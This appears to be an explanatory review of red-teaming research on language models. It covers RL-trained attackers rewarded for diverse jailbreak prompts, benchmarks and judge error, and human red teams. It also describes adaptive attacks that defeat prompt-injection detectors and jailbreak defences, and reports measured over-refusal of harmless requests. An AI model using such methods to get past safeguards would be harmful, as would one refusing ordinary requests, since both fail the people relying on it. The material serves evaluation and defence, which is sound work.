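*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) splits the work into two steps. First, a language model produces a long and varied list of goals, each with its own criterion for success. Then an attacker model learns to write prompts for those goals. It makes several attempts at each goal and receives a higher reward for a prompt that differs in style from its earlier attempts.

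Measuring style is the difficult part. Two prompts that ask for different crimes in exactly the same framing have different embeddings, because the topics differ. *CoFiBreak* makes the same objection to embedding distance as a measure of variety. Beutel and colleagues dealt with it by finding the directions in embedding space that correspond to the goals and subtracting them from each prompt's embedding. If s is what remains, the reward for a new prompt is

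1 − (highest similarity between s for the new prompt and s for any earlier one)

The reward for being different from earlier prompts uses the highest similarity instead of the average, so a near copy of even one earlier prompt gets almost no reward. The attacker's total reward multiplies this reward by its others, including the one for success, so a high score on one can't make up for failing at another.

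The method was tested on GPT-4 Turbo, and each version that involved training was trained three times. A variety score of 0 means all the prompts are alike.

| Attacker | Success | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded only for success | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
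| Varied goals and styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method's success rate is 17 points lower, but its prompts are nearly ten times as varied in style. Success here means that a general moderation program flagged the reply. When Beutel and colleagues measured whether the reply met the specific goal, the success rate was 15% when goals varied and 3% when both goals and styles varied. The attacker had largely learned to get some kind of unsafe reply, whatever the goal was. The curiosity result is also uncertain, because its success rate varied greatly between runs and its prompts looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their higher score.

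Yun and colleagues found a similar mismatch, in which some attackers scored well on embedding distance although most of their prompts fell into a few categories of harm. They proposed a "categorical distance", which is 0 if two prompts are in the same category and 1 if they aren't. Averaged over pairs of prompts, it gives the chance that two picked at random belong to different categories. It measures variety of harm but ignores style, so an attacker could score well while using the same framing for every prompt.

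*CoFiBreak* instead counts the distinct strategies that succeed. Its attacker found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many as the strongest competing method. The list of strategies is fixed, so a strategy outside it would not be counted.

### Attackers that face a changing target

Another way to stop an attacker from repeating itself is to retrain the target during the search, so that old prompts stop earning rewards. Yun and colleagues periodically trained the target to refuse the prompts found so far, then restarted the attacker from its original weights. This added about 6% to the training time.

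One experiment compared an attacker facing a changing target with the same attacker facing a fixed target. A model was trained on the prompts from each method and then tested on the prompts from the other. About 31% of the changing-target prompts got past the model trained on fixed-target prompts, while 0.07% of the fixed-target prompts got past the model trained on changing-target prompts.

In Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both attacker and defender and learns from both roles. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with an attacker trained against a fixed target. That attacker used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% in Self-RedTeam.

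Yet two later studies found that attackers used a narrower range of attacks over time, even though the target kept changing. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained separate attackers and defenders at Microsoft in a program called AdvGRPO, and the attackers settled on a few framings. Two recent techniques for keeping a model's choice of tokens random did not solve this, which makes sense if the same strategy can be worded in many ways.

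Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the narrowing over time. For each of 26 harmful requests, Tava calculated the average embedding distance between the attacker's prompts and compared it with the distance before training:

retention = (sum of distances after training) / (sum of distances before training)

After 24 updates to the attacker, retention was between 0.61 and 0.63 in all three runs, while the success rate against the original target had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, variety increased at first, so an early check would not have revealed a problem.

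These findings are compatible with those on Self-RedTeam, because Tava compared the trained attacker with its untrained self, while the Self-RedTeam study compared its attacker with one facing a fixed target. A changing target may slow the narrowing without preventing it. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that updating the defender delayed the loss of variety, but that the difference had disappeared by the 24th round. Yun and colleagues' restarts may also limit the narrowing, since returning an attacker to its original weights removes the habits it learned in training.

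### Saving finds as tests

Developers can save a successful prompt as a regression test, which they rerun whenever they change the model to check that an old fault has not returned. Each prompt needs several runs because replies are partly random. If 780 of 1,000 saved prompts use the same trick, a fix for that trick can raise the pass rate by 78 percentage points while leaving every other weakness in place. Reporting results by category shows which weaknesses remain. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels the attacks it finds by strategy and encoding, partly so that defenders can sort them and decide what to fix first.

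Open tools make such tests easier to repeat. Leon Derczynski, a computer scientist, released one called garak in 2023, and Nvidia now supports it. A "probe" sends prompts that use a particular technique, a "generator" connects to the model or chatbot under test, and a "detector" checks whether the attack worked. Garak then compiles a report. A developer can run the same probes on a new model by changing only the generator.

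Researchers also use open tools to run their experiments. Bullwinkel and colleagues used Microsoft's PyRIT to manage the exchanges between attacker and target. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used IBM's ARES to run the methods they compared with their own, so that all of them faced the same targets and judge. A clean report from any of these tools covers only the attacks someone ran and the failures the detector could recognise.

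### Training on finds

Developers can also use the prompts for adversarial training. Samvelyan and colleagues generated 1,500 prompts against Llama-2-7B, trained the model to refuse 1,200 of them and tested it on the other 300. The attack success rate on those 300 fell from 92% to 0.3%, but when they ran Rainbow Teaming again on the trained model, the success rate reached 39%. The 39% figure is the better guide to safety because the new search could adapt to the trained model.

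Training against a changing attacker also helps a model resist methods it hasn't seen. Liu and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam cut PAIR's success rate on a model with 14 billion parameters from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of X-Teaming, a program that attacks over several turns, fell less, from 76% to 66%, possibly because Self-RedTeam trains on single messages.

A model can pass all these tests by refusing everything, so researchers also need to measure whether it answers harmless requests. Lin and colleagues call it "overkill" when a model refuses a harmless question because it contains an alarming word, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer process. In one comparison by Liu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B complied with almost no harmful requests after a different kind of safety training, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

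Self-RedTeam and AdvGRPO both include harmless requests in training and reward the defender for answering them. The next table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them. The table also includes AdvGame, another method that trains an attacker and a defender together.

| Training | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
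|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 99.2% |
| Self-RedTeam | 48.9% | 97.9% |
| AdvGRPO, 7-billion-parameter attacker | 31.7% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14-billion-parameter attacker | 21.2% | 88.8% |
| AdvGame | 8.5% | 94.4% |

With the larger attacker, AdvGRPO made the model safer, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.8% to 11.2%. AdvGame's model was both safer and more willing to answer, which suggests that such a large increase in refusals is avoidable. The effect of AdvGRPO was also smaller on XSTest, another set of harmless requests that look suspicious, where the same model answered 93.6%, compared with 95.6% before training.

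AdvGRPO was less effective against the "DAN" prompts that people had shared online, reducing their success rate only from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect the attacker's narrow range of attacks left the defender unprepared for these prompts.

The ranking of these methods is uncertain because papers report different results for the same method. Bullwinkel and colleagues list Self-RedTeam as answering 82.8% of the harmless XSTest requests, a figure they took from the AdvGame paper, while Liu and colleagues report 96.0% with the same base model.

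## Benchmarks and the judging of success

Published success rates differ partly because studies have used different tests. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) examined earlier papers on automated red teaming and found at least nine different ways of running the test. Researchers released three benchmarks in 2024 to provide a common test, namely HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT.

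### What the three benchmarks standardise

HarmBench has 510 harmful requests. Of these, 110 come with an image, 100 come with a passage of background text, and 100 ask for copyrighted material. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 100 requests for developing attacks and defences and 410 for the final test, on which they forbid tuning. They also fix the length of the target's answer at 512 tokens. Earlier work had overlooked answer length, but it could change the success rate by up to 30% with judges that look for set phrases, presumably because a longer answer leaves more room for a refusal to appear.

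Some HarmBench requests come with background text, which makes them harder to satisfy without a language model. In a small test, one of the researchers used a search engine to look for answers to 20 requests from each of several datasets. The researcher found answers to half of the AdvBench requests and to none of the HarmBench requests with background text.

Mazeika and colleagues used HarmBench to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models. No attack worked well on all the models, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones in the same family, but resistance varied widely between families. How developers train a model therefore seems to matter more than the model's size.

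*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has only 100 harmful requests, but it pairs each with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request to plan a fake charity with a question about real businesses that misused donations. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, compared with 9% for Vicuna, so some of Llama-2's good results against attacks probably come from a general tendency to refuse.

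JailbreakBench has a public archive of attack prompts, the target models' answers and the judge's verdicts, so other researchers can grade the same answers again. The benchmark standardises the judge, the answer length and the target model's settings, but not the attack programs, because attackers should be free to adapt to each defence.

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) focused on the quality of requests and grading. They point out that 24 of AdvBench's 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions, and that other collections include unanswerable questions, such as whether the user has cancer "based on these symptoms" without listing any. Their own 313 requests cover six kinds of harm that all the major developers they checked prohibit. Current models refused every request when asked plainly. The answers are easy to check because a person with internet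 access could write a good one within an hour.

| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 510 harmful | 100 harmful, 100 harmless | 313 harmful |
| Judge | A fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, plus a text-matching program for copyright | Llama-3-70B with fixed instructions | A language model with a scoring guide, or a small fine-tuned model |
| Verdict | Yes or no | Yes or no | A score from 0 to 1 |

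### Scoring how useful an answer is

Many early judges counted an attack as successful if the answer did not contain a refusal. This can overstate success, because an answer that agrees to help and then rambles is no use to an attacker who wants instructions. One paper reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

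StrongREJECT therefore scores each answer by the formula

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The judge sets "refused" to 1 if the model refused and 0 otherwise. It also rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and a program rescales these ratings to between 0 and 1. Suppose a model doesn't refuse but gives a vague answer, rated 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness. These ratings become 0.25 and 0.5, which average to a score of 0.375. A judge that checked only for refusal would count the same answer as a complete success.

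To test the formula, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers from four models, and took the median rating as the truth. The table compares several judges with these ratings on the 0-to-1 scale. A positive bias means the judge rated attacks as more effective than the human raters did.

| Judge | Bias | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | 0.58 |
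| The scoring prompt from PAIR | +0.15 | 0.21 |
| OpenAI's moderation program | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| HarmBench's judge | +0.01 | 0.09 |
| StrongREJECT with the scoring guide | +0.01 | 0.08 |

Searching for refusal phrases tended to put the attacks in the wrong order, and its ranking of attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking. The moderation program scores fairly well in the table only because most of the answers were harmless. On answers that people considered at least partly harmful, its average error was 0.76.

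Souly and colleagues suspected that refusal-based judges overstate the success of jailbreaks because jailbreaks make models less capable. Attacks on a safety-trained model can't test this, since a poor answer might result from either its safety training or reduced ability. They therefore tried 37 kinds of jailbreak on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, so that only its ability could vary. They also tested GPT-4o on harmless exam questions with the same jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to produce worse answers. Exceptions included PAIR, which got detailed harmful answers from all three safety-trained models in the study.

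Mazeika and colleagues deliberately made the opposite choice in HarmBench. A model that clearly tries to write malicious code fails the test even if the code doesn't work, because they wanted to measure a model's safeguards separately from its skill. This rule is better for a developer who wants to know whether refusal training worked, since the next model may write code that does work. StrongREJECT's rule is better for estimating how much help an attacker would get today, but a model can score well on it simply because it lacks the ability to help. The UK AI Security Institute's *StrongREJECT*, a public implementation of the test, avoids some of this confusion by scoring refusal, specificity and convincingness separately.

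### How judges' errors distort success rates

A judge can count a harmless answer as a success (a false positive) or miss a harmful one (a false negative). Chao and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake when choosing a judge for PAIR. Three experts labelled 100 pairs of prompts and answers, about half of them successful jailbreaks, and the researchers compared six automated judges with the experts' majority vote. GPT-4 had 16% false positives and 7% false negatives. Llama Guard, a small model that Meta trained to screen conversations, had 7% false positives and 47% false negatives.

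The rate that a judge reports depends on these errors and on the true rate:

reported rate = true rate × (1 − false negatives) + (1 − true rate) × false positives

If 5% of attacks truly succeed, GPT-4 would report

0.05 × 0.93 + 0.95 × 0.16 ≈ 0.20

and Llama Guard would report

0.05 × 0.53 + 0.95 × 0.07 ≈ 0.09

With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack's measured success rate would be four times its true rate, and more than three-quarters of the answers counted as successes would be harmless. Llama Guard's estimate would be closer to the true rate, but this advantage disappears when attacks often succeed.

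| True success rate | GPT-4 reports | Llama Guard reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16% | 7% |
| 5% | 20% | 9% |
| 50% | 55% | 30% |
| 90% | 85% | 48% |

Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they gave priority to avoiding calling harmless answers jailbreaks. That choice suits a resistant model better than a weak one.

In principle, a researcher who knows the judge's error rates can calculate the true success rate from the reported one. But the 16% false positive rate comes from only eight mistakes on about 50 harmless items, so the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 29%. The correction is least reliable for the most resistant models. If GPT-4 reported a 20% success rate, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 14%.

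Error rates also depend on the answers being judged. JailbreakBench, whose authors include most of PAIR's, reports a second test on 200 attack prompts with their answers and 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Each cell gives false positives, then false negatives.

| Judge | 100 items | 300 items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16%, 7% | 10%, 9% |
| Llama Guard | 7%, 47% | 9%, 61% |
| Fixed rules | 23%, 16% | 64%, 9% |
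| HarmBench's judge | not tested | 27%, 13% |
| Llama-3-70B | not tested | 12%, 6% |

HarmBench's judge, which had almost no bias in the StrongREJECT comparison, made many false positives here, largely on the harmless examples that look suspicious.

A judge's errors distort the measured success rate more when the attack program also uses that judge during its search. PAIR searches until its judge approves an answer, so its final answers include some that the judge accepts by mistake. Chao and colleagues reported an 88% success rate for PAIR on Vicuna with Llama Guard as the judge. If Llama Guard missed 47% of successes regardless of the type of answer, the reported rate could never exceed 53%.

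Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues later ran PAIR and GCG on the same requests with nearly the same settings, but with Llama-3-70B as the final judge. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate was 69% and GCG's was 80%, compared with 88% and 56% when Llama Guard was the judge. The change of judge apparently reversed the order of the two methods. Llama Guard would have missed many of GCG's real successes, and GCG doesn't use a judge while it searches, so it couldn't try again after a miss. JailbreakBench now bars attacks and defences from using its final judge.

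Defences can exploit a judge too. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe a defence that runs the same judge as the test and blocks any answer it labels harmful. The defence would get a perfect safety score, although every harmful answer the judge misses would still get through. They also warn that an attack may fool the judge along with the target.

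More elaborate judges can agree more closely with human labels. Xu and colleagues tested seven judges on JailbreakBench's 300 labelled items. The best had several language models assess each answer and vote, and the overall success rate it measured differed from the human one by 0.34 percentage points. Llama Guard's rate differed by 8.33 points, but it ran 47 times as fast. False positives and false negatives can cancel out in an overall rate, but the voting judge was also very accurate on individual items.

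### Thirteen attacks on ten models

Xu and colleagues used 200 HarmBench requests to test 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4o graded the answers, Llama Guard served as a second grader, and computer science undergraduates settled disagreements. Developers have since replaced these models, but few studies have run so many attacks under one set of rules or measured so much besides whether the attacks succeeded.

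Average success rates across the 13 attacks ranged from 16.8% on OpenAI's o1-mini to 61.9% on Mistral-7B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 23.2% (the paper's text gives about 17%, which doesn't match its table). Newer models were not always more resistant. Qwen3-235B, from 2025, averaged 61.8%, slightly more than GPT-3.5 Turbo at 59.2%.

The study also compared how well the attacks' prompts transferred to three other models, how many tokens the attacks used per request against Llama-3-8B, and how much their results varied over ten attempts at the same request.

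| Attack | Main mechanism | Average success | Transfer success | Tokens | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | Human-designed strategy | 66.6% | 32.3% | 5,682 | 0.44 |
| ActorBreaker | Several turns | 61.4% | 30.6% | 81,789 | 0.15 |
| LLM-Adaptive | Output scores | 57.7% | 43.4% | 444,005 | 0.03 |
| CodeAttacker | Human-designed strategy | 54.6% | 18.0% | 889 | 0.06 |
| GPTFuzzer | Mutated templates | 52.2% | 7.8% | 15,959 | 0.24 |
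| PAIR | Attacker model | 50.2% | 28.4% | 74,162 | 0.31 |
| PAP | Human-designed strategy | 48.6% | 35.8% | 13,790 | 0.20 |
| Flip | Reordered text | 41.5% | 22.9% | 2,406 | 0.11 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Attacker model | 40.2% | 30.0% | 57,205 | 0.12 |
| Multijail | Weakness in some languages | 29.7% | 19.2% | 1,827 | 0.18 |
| CipherChat | Weakness with ciphers | 27.4% | 3.7% | 3,890 | 0.27 |
| DrAttack | Human-designed strategy | 25.6% | 11.4% | 13,734 | 0.12 |
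| BON | Altered text | 18.1% | 4.1% | 28,781 | 0.16 |

The attacks rank quite differently on success rate, consistency, transfer and token use. ReNeLLM had the highest average success rate but was the least consistent. LLM-Adaptive was the most consistent and transferred best, but it used about 500 times as many tokens as CodeAttacker. GPTFuzzer came fifth for success and eleventh for transfer.

An attack's average success rate can also be far from its rate on every individual model. LLM-Adaptive succeeded at least 91% of the time on six of the ten models and at most 5% of the time on the other four. ActorBreaker had a similar average, but its rates ranged from 25% to 79.5%. Xu and colleagues measure this difference with a concentration index from economics. They calculate each model's share of an attack's total success, square the shares and add them up. An attack that worked equally well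 on all ten models would score 0.10, and one that worked on a single model would score 1. ActorBreaker scored 0.11 and LLM-Adaptive 0.16, which is about the score of an attack that worked equally well on six models and never on the others.

The variation scores match the spread of ten yes-or-no results, so an attack that fails all ten times appears perfectly consistent. This may explain why DrAttack and AutoDAN-Turbo have the same variation score, although AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded far more often. Failures also affect comparisons of token use. BON used less than half as many tokens per request as PAIR, but it succeeded on only 11% of requests to Llama-3-8B, compared with PAIR's 37%. Dividing tokens per request by success rate gives roughly 262,000 tokens per success for BON and 200,000 for PAIR.

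Small differences in this study probably mean little, because two tables in the paper give different results for some of the same attacks, models and requests. PAIR's success rate on Mistral-7B is 79.5% in one table and 96% in the other, and Flip's rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 26.5% in one and 5% in the other.

### When two success rates can be compared

Using the same benchmark does not guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability. To specify that probability, a researcher has to define what counts as success, which requests matter, and the conditions the attacker works under, including how many attempts count towards one result. Two success rates are comparable if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing and both estimates are accurate.

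Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of the first requirement is a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues of GCG with a method that only changes how the target samples its answers. The sampling method succeeded 89% of the time on Llama-2-13B, and GCG 31%. But the sampling method drew 392 answers to each request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while GCG drew only one. With 392 answers, a 1% chance of success per answer gives about a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to one between two-year survival under one medical treatment and three-year survival under another.

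To find out what caused the difference, they repeated the experiment on two Llama-2 models, drawing 49 answers to every request under each of 49 sampling settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the chance that at least one of 49 answers succeeded rose considerably as sampling became more random. More random sampling raised the chance of success for many requests from almost zero to a small amount, which mattered only because the attacker had so many tries.

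Repeating a plain request can work nearly as well as a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama-2-7B 50 times each, using very random sampling, and got at least one successful answer for 83% of them. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues, the best method reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts per request, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap may not be real. Chouldechova and colleagues think that anyone proposing a new attack should show that it works better than repeating the plain request.

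Their second requirement can fail because of the requests themselves. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political requests, a category OpenAI supposedly prohibited. When Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against OpenAI's policy, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly allowed. Their own experiment has the same problem because it used the same 160 requests. Repeated sampling may have rivalled the best jailbreak partly because many of the requests didn't need one.

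The judge can also distort a comparison between two models, even when it is equally accurate on both. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time on each model, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. But it has 24% false negatives and 16% false positives on the first model, and 10% and 30% on the second, so it reports success rates of 46% and 60%. They cite a similar case from practice, in which another team found that two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely for harmful compliance, but seldom made this error with other models.

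Chouldechova and colleagues propose four remedies:

- State exactly what the success rate is meant to measure, including the kind of attacker.
- Compare only quantities that would support the conclusion, such as success within the same number of attempts.
- Check that a model which answers the chosen requests would really be doing something wrong.
- Report the judge's errors separately for each model and attack, and correct for them where they differ.

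These remedies are sensible but take a lot of work, because people have to label answers for every combination of model and attack. Some red teaming doesn't need them, since a developer who finds one dangerous answer has learned something useful without measuring a success rate.

A further obstacle is that the models change. Rando and colleagues note that companies often update commercial models without announcing it, so a later team may not be testing the same system. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem in a system card for GPT-5.6, where the comparison figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to understand attacks scientifically should work on narrower problems with formal definitions, and treat demonstrations of real vulnerabilities as separate work.

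### Saturation and training on the test

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score close to the maximum, so that it can no longer tell them apart. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores for six models on five safety tests, as of November 2025. A score of 1 is the best possible. On four of the tests, no model scored below 0.92. HarmBench still separated them:

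| Model | HarmBench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 |

GPT-5 has almost no room to improve on this test, so the test would be of little use for measuring progress in OpenAI's later models. Averaging the five tests hides most of the remaining differences. Grok-4's average was 0.84, more than twice its HarmBench score.

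Results from 2026 suggest that fixed attacks are losing effectiveness much faster than adaptive ones. AIS's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, with three models voting on every apparent success. Attacks that only disguised the request had almost stopped working, but the strongest adaptive search still succeeded against Opus 4.8 on roughly one request in nine. AIS ran one of its adaptive attacks against Fable 5 only at partial scale and treats the result as a lower bound, so the study doesn't support a simple ranking of the two models.

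Whether a benchmark uses single messages or conversations also affects how models rank. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested commercial models both ways for Cisco, which sells AI security products, and the models ranked differently in the two tests. A model that leads on a single-message benchmark may therefore not be the safest choice for a product that holds long conversations.

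High scores on public tests also raise the suspicion that developers trained on them. HarmBench's requests have been public since February 2024. Xu and colleagues wrote new requests that overlapped little with HarmBench, and found that newer models still resisted attacks better than older ones, though by a slightly smaller margin. They also fine-tuned two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on HarmBench itself. The attacks' average success rate on HarmBench fell by 27.9 percentage points to 32.1%, still well above the 19.8% for o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They conclude that exposure to the benchmark explains only part of the newer models' advantage.

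How far such training generalises is less clear than the reported results suggest. The reported drop in success rate on the new requests, 26.1 points, was almost as large as on HarmBench. But all 13 success rates for the fine-tuned Qwen model on the new requests are identical to those for the fine-tuned Mistral model on HarmBench, which looks like a copying error. For Mistral alone, the average fell from 64% to 28% on HarmBench, but only from 55% to 37% on the new requests. If those figures are right, training on the benchmark improved resistance to its own requests about twice as much as to new ones.

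Private tests avoid this problem but create others. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests from real use and human red-teamers, and reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better and refused fewer harmless ones. Such requests are probably closer to what the model will face than a public list from 2024, and other companies can't train on them. However, outsiders can't check the requests or the grading, or run the same test on a competitor's model.

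Benchmarks can also measure effort instead of success rate. The research organisation FAR.AI does this in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which ranks models by the estimated cost of reliably jailbreaking them. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold across the four models tested, so this measure is still far from saturated.

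## Human red teams, competitions and bounties

Researchers measure an automated attacker's effort in queries and tokens, but they can measure a human attacker's in hours and dollars. Several companies have now paid for enough human attacks to make the hour and dollar counts informative.

### Paying a crowd to attack

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker chose a topic and tried to make an AI assistant behave badly in conversation. At every turn the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which doubled the chances of catching a bad reply. The workers produced 38,961 attacks and rated their own success on each from 0 to 4.

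The assistant ran on four types of model, each in three sizes from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. The first was a plain language model. The second had a prompt containing 14 examples of good conduct. The third generated 16 replies, and the worker saw only the two that a reward model scored as least harmful. The researchers trained the fourth by reinforcement learning to score higher on the same reward model.

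The models trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they got larger, while size made little difference to the other types. Choosing the best of 16 replies gave the most protection at any size, though often by making the assistant evasive. The models with the good-conduct prompt were no harder to attack than the plain ones. This surprised Ganguli and colleagues, because the same prompt had reduced toxic replies in their earlier tests with fixed questions.

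The trend with size is weaker evidence than it looks, because it appears in the reward model's scores but not in the workers' own ratings, and reinforcement learning had trained those models to score well on that same reward model. The human ratings were also unreliable. When three reviewers reread 1,000 of the attacks, their agreement with one another and with the original worker was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised agreement to 0.49.

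About 50 of the 324 crowd workers wrote about 80% of the attacks. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, and some saved time by reusing one sentence with different words filled in. Nobody tried to get the models to write harmful code, although the models had been trained partly on code. Ganguli and colleagues themselves found role-play attacks that were missing from the crowd's data. They didn't know whether the workers had the expertise to judge answers about weapons or chemistry.

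### Professionals against six programs

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced red teamers, most of whom had tested at least three leading language models before those models were released. Their successful attacks make up the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset, which has 2,912 prompts in 537 conversations.

Red teamers attacked four versions of Llama-3-8B, each with a different published defence, using 240 requests from HarmBench. The first red teamer had 30 minutes to get a harmful answer. If the attempt only partly succeeded, a second person started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. An answer had to pass both human review and a final check by GPT-4o.

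Li and colleagues compared human red teamers with six automated single-message attacks. They counted a request as an automated success if any of the six worked, which favoured the automated attacks. The humans still had a higher success rate on the three defences where a direct comparison was possible, by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. Their successful attacks took an average of 12.6 to 17.3 minutes, depending on the defence.

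The researchers could not run their automated attacks on the fourth defence, CYGNET. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for every automated attack they tried, but the human red teamers succeeded on 70.4% of requests. The red teamers also succeeded more often against CYGNET than against RR, an open defence that had looked weaker in automated tests.

This study changed both the attacker and the number of turns, so their effects can't be separated. About 92% of the successful HarmBench conversations took more than one turn, but nobody asked the same people to try with one message. Controlled tests of the number of turns have given mixed results. Ha and colleagues later merged each conversation in the dataset into a single message, and most still worked on other models, which suggests that the human writers mattered more than the number of turns. Another difference is that the people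 could react to the defence they faced, while the programs ran with their default settings.

General skill at jailbreaking was less useful when the request needed specialist knowledge. Li and colleagues also tested a model whose developers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge of biology. The red teamers had no technical background in biosecurity, and the 30-minute limit proved too short, so the researchers dropped it and stopped after 240 hours in total. The red teamers again beat the six programs combined, by 25.6 points, but succeeded less often than against any of the HarmBench defences.

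### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

The programs in that comparison may have lost because nobody had tuned them to the defences. Nasr and colleagues tested tuned attacks against 12 published defences, choosing for each the kind of attack they thought most likely to work and adapting it to that defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

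All the attacks used by Nasr and colleagues follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores them by how the target responds, selects the most promising, and updates how it proposes the next ones. In a gradient-based attack, the update changes individual tokens. In reinforcement learning, it changes the weights of an attacker model, and in a search, it changes a pool of prompts that a language model rewrites. A person does much the same by trial and error. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence can't count as robust if even one version of this loop defeats it.

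Only two of the 12 defences faced jailbreaks. One adds an optimised safety prompt, and the other, Circuit Breakers, retrains the model to disrupt harmful processing inside it. Adaptive attacks succeeded on 98% and 100% of HarmBench requests respectively. The other ten faced prompt injections, and for seven of those the researchers published a detailed comparison between a fixed attack and their adaptive search:

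| Defence | What it does | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed, search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed, search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30%, 100% | 0%, 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28%, 99% | 0%, 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21%, 95% | 0%, 69% |
| Protect AI | Detects injections | 15%, 90% | 0%, 81% |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 0%, 71% | 0%, 49% |
| PromptGuard | Detects injections | 26%, 94% | 0%, 75% |
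| Model Armor | Detects injections | 28%, 90% | 0%, 56% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares | 0%, 89% | 0%, 71% |

The first row shows how a poor defence can get a good score. GPT-5 Mini with no defence resisted the fixed attack every time, so any defence added to it would have appeared perfect. The table also shows that the model matters as much as the defence. Spotlighting made almost no difference to Gemini but seems to have helped GPT-5 Mini considerably, though Nasr and colleagues expect that attackers with a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

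The defences Protect AI and PIGuard each cut the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

### How much effort a test should assume

Nasr and colleagues give their attacker a large computing budget so that the result reflects the strength of the defence. Cryptographers also rely on attackers having limited computing power, but breaking a good cipher takes more computation than any existing technology can provide. A defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours offers no comparable protection. On this view, testers can try hard to break a defence and fail, but they can never prove that it is robust.

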